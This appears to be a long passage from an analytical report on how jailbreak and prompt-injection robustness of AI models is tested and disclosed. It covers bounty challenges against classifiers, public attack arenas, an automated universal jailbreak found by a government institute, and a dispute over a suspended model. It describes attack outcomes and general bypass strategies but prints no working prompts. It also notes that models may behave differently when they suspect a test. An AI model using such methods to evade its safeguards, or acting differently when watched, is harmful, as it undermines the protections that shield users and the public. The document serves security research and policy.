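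The overlap seems greater in the prompt-injection tests. OpenAI trains Astra against an automated attacker developed through its GPT-Red program, and it also uses GPT-Red to produce the tests. The 99.79% score, and a score of 99.99% on attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions, could therefore partly reflect training against similar attacks. OpenAI also had Gray Swan, a company that sells red-teaming tools, test Astra for prompt injection, which is a useful check on OpenAI's own results.

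Rando and colleagues argue that a true held-out test set no longer exists for models trained on nearly the whole internet. Any jailbreak posted online may already be in the training data, so even a carefully separated test may not be entirely new to the model.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. If a model refuses partly because it suspects a test, it will look more robust in the system card than it is in use. How much this affects jailbreak scores is unclear.

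### What outside testers can add

The Astra card names UK AISI and Apollo Research as outside evaluators of alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends). It also names UK AISI for tests of how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. The overview mentions external jailbreak testing, but the jailbreak section names no outside tester. The outside tester in Anthropic's summary for Fable 5.1 is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and its work concerned automated AI research.

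UK AISI has broken the safeguards on earlier OpenAI models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, as cited by the security vendor Penligent, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and put mitigations in place, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. The public learned that these jailbreaks existed and how widely they worked, but did not get enough detail to reproduce them.

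Outside testers publish far more about what the models can do. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI reported that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates that Irregular, a security firm, measured at each level of difficulty. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 without the public version's cyber guardrails, so its result shows what the model could do after a successful jailbreak but not how hard the jailbreak would be.

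Outside testers may also evaluate a different version of a model from the one released. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. That difference probably made METR's test more cautious, but a jailbreak test on an early version could either overstate or understate the released model's robustness.

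### Independent grades and shared tests

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, has graded developers' safety practices since 2024 through a panel of outside experts on AI and governance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report the risk assessment grades from its Summer 2026 index. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, which means "uneven validity or elicitation" and "little external input". Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a D−.

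These grades are useful because the panel does not work for the companies and applies one scale to all five. But the panel grades practices and does not attack the models, and it can only grade what it can learn about a company's testing. Companies with the same grade can also have different practices. Google DeepMind has the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, although by Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account only those two give outsiders any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. A C+ is a reason to doubt the quality of a company's evidence, but it does not mean that the company's model is easy to jailbreak.

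Other groups run the same attacks on many companies' models. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker includes a test in which prompts contain instructions meant to change the model's behavior. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that these attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia helped to introduce 12 of the tracker's 17 tests, so at least its own model's result does not look like favoritism. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain differences this large, but the 0.2-point gap between Argon and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon could easily be noise.

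Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial test. The index rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. However, the adversarial test uses common techniques, which developers are most likely to have trained against, so a good score is weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker with a new method.

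### The case for withholding the attacks

Developers have good reasons not to publish their test prompts. A working universal jailbreak would give strangers access to whatever the model can do, which for models as capable as Astra could include serious cyberattacks. Releasing an attacker such as GPT-Red would be worse, since people could use it to produce new jailbreaks. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want much more openness, would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Publishing the prompts would also spoil them as a test, as MLCommons fears for its own benchmark.

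In-house teams also have the most access. They can attack the model without its classifiers, train attackers against it for as long as they like, and keep every old version for comparison. Few outsiders can do any of this, and some have had less than a week to test a model.

Developers also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to safety. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that companies might avoid documenting risks because the records could help people sue them.

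The safety reasons justify withholding prompts and attack programs, but not the type of attack, the number of attempts, the exact version of the system or the grader's error rate. A company could answer the first five questions in every system card without helping an attacker much. It could also report how its private attacks perform against an open model that outsiders know to be weak, which would show whether the attacks can expose weaknesses.

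Of the four things an honest evaluation needs, developers come closest to providing strong attacks. OpenAI's adaptive multi-turn test is better than the tests in most academic defense papers. But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had done its own intensive automated red-teaming, so OpenAI's attacks were not the best available.

Their reports are much weaker on verifiability. Outsiders have confirmed some failures, but they cannot confirm a high refusal rate on prompts they have never seen. The scores are comparable only within a single card, where the company runs the same prompts on several models, and even there the choice of prompts can favor the newest model. Only the company can reproduce the results, and only if it has kept the old models, prompts and graders.

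## Public red-teaming challenges as a substitute for released code

A developer that keeps its test attacks private can still invite the public to attack its defense. In a public red-teaming challenge, the organizer gives people access to a guarded model, sets goals such as getting answers to forbidden questions, and pays those who succeed. Nobody has to release an attack program or a model's weights. Anthropic has repeatedly used such challenges to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which protect its Claude models.

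### The prototype and its invited testers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier that screens what users send to the model and another that screens its replies. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model turns it into training examples for the classifiers. The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

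Anthropic ran the challenge through HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programs. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic described the system's architecture to the testers and gave them ten forbidden questions. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions the model answered.

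A language model graded each answer by comparing it with answers from a version of Claude trained without refusals. An answer passed if it earned at least half as many points for detail as the unrestricted answers earned on average. For most of the program, testers could see which answers had passed and try again.

After two months, none of the 113 reports had passed on all ten questions, and nine had passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted answers gave, no report passed on more than five. The paper's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is conservative, since the mean estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

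The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for a real product. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged its answer. Anthropic did not count this against the classifiers. That is fair when judging the method, but an attacker could have used the same error in a deployed product.

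Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading, with answers that earned points without giving much usable help. This suggests that the classifiers did better than the scores imply. It also means that some testers were exploiting the grader instead of looking for a real jailbreak.

### A week open to the public

From February 3 to February 10, 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. According to the company's own account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part, spending a total of about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. On February 5 Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

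Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline-universal one, partly because that participant had to supply pieces of the final answer. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. If it had closed the demonstration after five days, it could truthfully have reported that nobody had passed all eight levels.

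The invited testers had probably spent more hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. But the demonstration used different questions, grading and participants, so the two results do not show which system was stronger. Anthropic points out that participants in the demonstration learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them in a real product.

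Afterwards Anthropic published the winners' names, the general strategies that worked and the grader's error rate, but not the winning prompts, so an outsider who wants to know whether the same jailbreak would beat a later version of the defense has to ask Anthropic.

### Four versions and a falling rate

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of the system. The newest, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks all traffic with a detector that monitors the model's internal activity and uses very little compute. The detector passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier that evaluates the question and answer together. In a month-long trial on real traffic, this version flagged 0.05% of queries, so it is practical to use, unlike the prototype.

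Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on this version, for bounties of up to $35,000. None found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, succeeded on at least six questions, which the researchers call a high-risk vulnerability. That attack seems to fit the definition of a universal jailbreak in an early footnote of the paper, which requires only that it consistently work on a majority of the target questions. The claim of "no universal jailbreak" therefore depends on the stricter requirement of all eight.

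| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million attempts | Jailbreaks that answered every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Single classifier reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in the bounty program |
| Newest version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

The fall from 18.7 to 5.1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the newest version's rate is based on a single discovery. If its true rate matched the last generation's, testers would find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If its true rate matched the two-stage version's, that chance would be about 48%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but one person's attempts build on each other,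 so the real uncertainty is larger.

Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two versions. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, paid less for attacks that answered only some questions, and gave testers sample questions with their scoring guides. The lower pay for partial attacks would tend to reduce the number of high-risk reports, while the samples and guides would tend to increase it.

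Cunningham and colleagues disclose the most important result in a footnote, which is that expert testers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants had made 569,000 attempts without finding one. UK AISI has since broken safeguard classifiers of this kind with its own automated attack. Both cases show that a crowd's failure to find a universal jailbreak does not mean that none exists.

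### People against an automated search

Two researchers from HackAPrompt, which had run a large public prompt-injection contest in 2023, organized the human contest in the study of twelve defenses. They tested ten models and five defenses on AgentDojo tasks, hiding both the models' names and the defenses.

Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each task, and anyone who found a shorter one could take the prize. Attacks that used fewer tokens also earned more points, and the seven top scorers won between $250 and $8,000 each. These rules gave contestants a reason to keep refining attacks that already worked, though not necessarily to make them more reliable.

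Together, the contestants broke all 29 selected scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search. But a scenario counted as broken if any contestant broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search ran only once per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The contest is therefore strong evidence that all 29 defended systems could be broken, but weaker evidence that a typical expert outperforms an attack program. The crowd's result matters more to a defender deciding whether to trust a defense, because real attackers can share what they find.

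The success rates per submission show how little a contest can reveal about the value of a defense. With the PromptGuard filter, success against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that only blocks text can hardly make a model easier to attack, so different people probably attacked the two versions, or contestants reused prompts that had worked on the unprotected one. With Spotlighting, success against the same model also rose, from 28.8% to 43.7%, but success against xAI's Grok 4 fell from 10.9% to 2.7%.

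### The large arenas of 2025 and 2026

The red-teaming company Gray Swan runs the largest public contests on its online platform. Government institutes and AI developers sponsor them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one from spring 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later one. Both contests tested AI agents, so they mostly concerned prompt injection and violations of company policy.

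| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Duration | About a month | Three weeks |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Targets | 22 models in 44 scenarios | 13 models in 41 scenarios |
| What participants knew | The harmful goal, but not the model's name | The harmful goal and the conversation so far, but not the model's name |
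| What counted as success | The agent broke a stated policy | The agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hid this from the user |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

Attackers broke every model in both contests. In the later one, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both groups of organizers ranked models by success rate, which is reasonable for comparing models that the same crowd attacked under the same rules. But participants could choose their targets, and Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

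Dziemian and colleagues also plotted the number of successful attacks against the number of attempts. For every model, the count rose in roughly a straight line until the end, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks. A longer contest would probably have found more, so a model's total number of breaks reflects the length of the contest as much as the model.

In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams tried to plant instructions that would get past various defenses, each tested on Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. With one of the filters, 23 teams beat the Phi-3 system and 6 beat the GPT-4o mini system. With all the defenses combined, 3 teams beat the Phi-3 system and none beat the GPT-4o mini system. Since the combined defenses failed on Phi-3, the zero on GPT-4o mini may depend a good deal on the model and on how many teams kept trying.

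### What an unclaimed prize shows

Like any other test, a challenge gives a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, because participants try only the attacks they think of in the time allowed and for the prize offered. If someone wins, the organizer learns that the defense can be broken and usually how, but if nobody does, the organizer learns only that it resisted those participants for that prize.

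Pay was often low. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in bounties for the prototype, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. The February demonstration paid about $15 an hour and offered no prize for the first two days. The 2026 arena's prize money came to about 15 cents per attempt. These averages don't show the top prizes, which attract the best people, but a skilled attacker who expects to spend 100 hours and perhaps win nothing may well decide not to take part. Others may stay away because accepting a bounty would require them to keep quiet. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers might have found stronger attacks with better incentives, since the program paid out as soon as an answer was half as detailed as an unrestricted one.

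The sponsor also chooses what counts as a win. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that he was disappointed by Anthropic's goal of a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. By his standard the prototype had failed, since nine reports included substantial answers to more than six questions. Anthropic argues that a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps, so occasional answers are much less dangerous. This is plausible for weapons that take many steps to make, but less so where one good answer could do serious harm.

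The choice of questions matters too. Attackers succeeded on the prototype's hardest question in only 4 reports and on its easiest in more than 30. A sponsor who picked only questions like the hardest would have made the same system look much more robust.

A challenge has two advantages over released attack code. It brings in human attackers, and it works on systems whose weights are private. But nobody can rerun it on the next defense. A new challenge draws different people with different experience, and the organizer has to pay again.

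### Keeping the attacks

Organizers can recover some of that lost reproducibility by saving the attacks and replaying them, which lets them compare new models without recruiting a new crowd. After the 2025 arena, the researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models broke policy in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10, most models did so in nearly all of them.

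It was still a static test. That matters less when the new target resembles the old ones. The 2025 attacks worked well on new models, many of which shared weaknesses with the models in the contest. Attacks made for one unusual defense carry over less well. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of the attempts to jailbreak their prototype and replayed them against a model with no safety training or classifiers. Only about 16% got harmful answers. They think many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. A defender who replayed those prompts against another system would record a low success rate even if that system was poorly defended.

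Organizers have made different decisions about publication:

- Anthropic keeps its collection. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming to compare new classifiers, taking them only from testers whose exchanges had never gone into training.
- The organizers of the 2025 arena planned to publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, so that developers could not tune their models to known attacks. They also intended to refresh the attacks through later contests.
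- The organizers of LLMail-Inject released the submissions as a public dataset. Participants had agreed to this when they signed up.
- Dziemian and colleagues divided the attacks among different recipients. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received everything.

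The public got much less from the last of these. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks for a benchmark and published 95 of them, or about 3.5%. All 95 had worked against Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and had failed to transfer to any closed model. This choice protects users of commercial products, but it leaves the public with the attacks least useful for checking those products.

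Dziemian and colleagues published the software for running the scenarios, but not the attacks, so that researchers can test their own attacks on any model. An outsider with a strong automated attack program could use the software to repeat much of the contest on a new defense at any time, without a crowd. Outsiders without such a program can take up the team's offer to run the full benchmark on request. The team also hopes to hold a new contest every quarter, because it expects any fixed set of attacks to go out of date quickly.

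## Sharing attacks privately among trusted evaluators

The organizers of the 2026 prompt-injection arena gave all their successful attacks to two government institutes and published only 95 of them. People who favor private sharing think this is roughly the right division, because it gives the attacks to those who have to repair or judge a defense while keeping them from criminals.

### What a closed circle can do

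Private sharing helps keep attacks from criminals, and developers also give trusted testers access and materials they would never give strangers. When UK AISI attacked the classifiers guarding Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, it used accounts that were exempt from bans, and Anthropic supplied the biology questions for scoring the attack on its own system. Davies and colleagues expect that an ordinary account would probably have lost access for setting off so many alarms. Even with the attack code, a stranger would therefore have struggled to repeat the test on the real products.

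Trusted evaluators can also test with unpublished attacks that defenders haven't trained against. They can report these attacks to the developer first, so that users get a fix before attackers learn the method.

Sharing attacks privately helps the public only if the testers are skilled, don't depend on the developer's goodwill and are free to report what they found. Existing arrangements differ a good deal on these points.

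### Who holds the attacks and who may publish

Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test safeguards before and after release. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and intended to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the developers give the testers deep access to their systems. Because the work is voluntary, a company that dislikes the findings could presumably stop taking part.

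The table compares this testing with four other arrangements. The entries on bounties and on the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, draw on Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

| Arrangement | Who holds the attacks | Who sees the results | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by UK AISI and CAISI | The institute, and the developer once it has been told | Institute and developer | Both have published summaries; UK AISI has also published a partial description of an attack |
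| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Member firms | Outsiders do not know how much members use it |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks | The finder and the company | The company | The company; the finder only with its consent |
| Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks | The finder and Anthropic | Anthropic, and any other affected company the finder tells | The finder, after agreeing on timing with Anthropic |
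| MLCommons benchmark with hidden prompts | MLCommons | Authorized auditors; the public sees a grade for each model | MLCommons |

In four of the five, the public gets its information from the organization that made the defense, an industry body or a government. Only Anthropic's cyber program lets an independent finder publish without an employer's or a company's permission, and even there the company has a say in the timing.

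MLCommons keeps testers more separate from the organizations being tested than the bounties do, since it attacks other organizations' models and grades them on one scale. But to judge whether its attacks were any good, readers have to trust a review by a single member organization.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could remove the worst limit on visiting testers, who have sometimes had less than a week with a model. People outside the companies would benefit less unless the evaluators could publish unfavorable results without the company's consent. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may also be more reluctant than visitors to embarrass them.

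### An attack disclosed without its code

On February 17, 2026, UK AISI announced that its automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against the classifiers guarding Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, including a system that had mostly withstood thousands of hours of public red-teaming. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have counted as a universal jailbreak in its bounty program.

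The institute told both companies in advance and released no code or attack strings with its paper. It also held back the improvements that made the search efficient and stable, the manual jailbreaks it used on the models behind the classifiers, and some of its methods for getting fuller answers. An outsider can learn from the paper why such classifiers are vulnerable but can't easily run the attack on a new one.

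Davies and colleagues published the idea partly to help defenders. The attack exploits a general property of classifiers, so no single patch would remove the weakness, and people who use classifiers for other purposes needed to know about it. The research also suggested a remedy, looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each exchange separately. Other defenders would not have learned this from an unexplained announcement that the classifiers had failed.

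The public has good reason to believe the result even though it can't run the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI both reproduced the attack on their own products, though either would have benefited from showing that it didn't work. A private finding is most credible when someone who would benefit from disproving it has confirmed it. A private report that a defense survived rarely gets such confirmation, because the developer wants the result to be true and the tester may need the developer's permission to test the next model.

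### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The events of June 2026 show what happens when two parties with opposite interests look at private evidence and neither concedes.

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

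On Friday at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order under export-control law barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on Saturday. He said a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails that keep Fable's users away from the cyber capabilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the guardrails or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior White House official told Politico, in remarks quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,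 that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security threat but offering no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. It described the findings as a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall models over jailbreaks this narrow, nearly all new releases would stop.

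The June 12 statement omitted that, in one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and reported that all eight other models it tried, including one of its own small models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. That may well be right, but people who had relied on the June 12 statement did not know that the report contained an exploit.

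The two sides also seem to have been measuring different things. Anthropic judged the output that got past the guardrails, which was ordinary work that weaker models could do. Sacks judged the abilities the guardrails were holding back, and an official told Axios that other models did not worry the administration because they were less capable than Mythos. By Sacks's reasoning, even a small bypass is serious because nobody knows how far it can be extended. An evaluator could have settled much of this by trying many variants of the technique and checking whether any of them reached abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic says the reported technique did not, but that finding covers only one technique, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it wanted its model back.

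### One outside reader

Before the order, Anthropic privately showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty program. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report. According to her, the researchers used open-source code with publicly listed flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She says Fable 5 refused at first but then helped with what she considers routine defensive work, after which the researchers did several steps by hand. She concluded that the behavior could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders.

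Moussouris was well qualified and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic had chosen her, and that was enough for the other side to discount her opinion. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that an official told Axios the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". An unnamed source suggested that bringing her in might have helped provoke the controls.

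About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. By Moussouris's own account, her colleagues had not yet read the report. They had good general reasons for their view because they knew what other models could already do with code, but they could not say whether this report contained anything unusual. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, cited the administration's hostility toward Anthropic and questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. Many people outside the dispute probably decided whom to believe based on what they already thought of Anthropic or the administration.

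The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's opinion should carry weight because CAISI is part of the department that issued the order. But this is Anthropic's summary of that opinion, and if CAISI did think the original safeguards were that strong, the emergency is harder to explain.

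Anthropic acknowledges that the repair, a new classifier, stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and sends them to an older model. Moussouris objects in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense. Whether the tradeoff was reasonable depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, which the affected users could not find out.

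### Scoring severity

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may then raise the level, for instance if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, but may not lower it.

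CNAS proposed its own four criteria a few days earlier, for use by the US government. The two sets overlap but do not match.

| What is being judged | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the result is | Capability gain over existing tools | Unlocks |
| How many tasks it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
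| Whether it works in long agent tasks as well as single questions | No separate criterion | Depth |

Capability gain matters most in Anthropic's version. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer, scoring stops there and the result is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner already detects the flaw. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall even if the defense is just as weak as before.

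The Fable 5 report would probably have scored CJS-0 on the scale if Anthropic's tests on eight other models were accurate, and much higher if the technique had given access to part of Mythos. The two sides can use the scale to identify which fact they disagree about, but people without the evidence can't use it to establish that fact.

Discoverability causes a different problem. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, since criminals are less likely to have a secret technique yet. But how often an attack beats the defense doesn't depend on how many people know it. A company can therefore keep its severity scores down by keeping its reporters quiet, and a jailbreak's level could jump on the day someone posts it. Anthropic's later claim to have found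 no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" in Fable 5.1 could be true even if it had found broad jailbreaks that scored lower because few people knew them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the CJS scale and want other companies to join in and extend it beyond cybersecurity. For now, researchers submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic, which reviews them itself.

### Nondisclosure terms, self-grading and missing channels

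Private sharing works only if people who find attacks can share them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these people often can't. Both have direct experience. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so he also has a professional interest in how companies treat outside testers.

Their first complaint concerns the agreements researchers must sign to join bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." The older norm in ordinary software security was an embargo of a few months while the vendor prepared a fix, during which researchers could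 privately warn other affected parties. The bounty terms have no such time limit, and it is unclear whether a researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may tell the competitor.

This last restriction is hard to defend on safety grounds because it keeps an attack from a defender who needs it. Member firms could share such an attack through the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders don't know how often they do. Companies that aren't members would still not hear about the attack.

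The strict terms may also lead people to publish their attacks. Many who find jailbreaks post them on the social network X instead of signing an agreement. When OpenAI advertised a bounty for biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News mostly criticized it, partly because those who signed had no recourse if the company rejected their submission.

The second complaint is that companies grade the reports themselves. Researchers often can't see the rubrics, and the rubrics differ, so a report that one company treats as an emergency may be a low priority at another. FAR.AI has contacts at most of the large developers, but Gleave finds that they dispute the severity of the problems it reports, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act.

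The third complaint is that outside the two bounty programs there is often nowhere to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across disciplines, and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a method, and they got no acknowledgment. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

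Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks avoids most of these faults. Anyone can submit without signing a nondisclosure agreement, though the program pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, not because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous than weapons-related ones. Anthropic might reply that a leaked weapons jailbreak could do more lasting harm. That would justify keeping prompts and answers secret, but not concealing whether a jailbreak existed or how long it took to fix.

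### Proposals for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest repairs that each company could make at once:

- limit nondisclosure terms to full prompts and harmful outputs, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected companies
- publish the severity rubric and let an independent expert hear appeals
- publish figures on how often management overrules the expert
- keep reporting channels open all year and for more kinds of harm

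In the longer run they want an independent clearinghouse that would check who is submitting, grade every report on one scale, and notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a repair. Afterwards the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty paid by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long each repair took. Outsiders would still not see the attacks, but they would have a count of failures kept by someone other than the developer, which no system card now offers.

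Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an early piece of this. In July 2026, a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, open-source software that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has long coordinated the disclosure of software flaws. It has no power to make a company respond.

CNAS recommends that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, meet model providers every month to review whether attackers or defenders are ahead, and run a permanent process for new jailbreaks. The process would involve reproducing each reported attack and its variants, testing it on models from across the industry, rating its severity and deciding what to make public. In June 2026, this would have shown whether variants of Amazon's technique led to anything that other models could not do, which was the main factual question.

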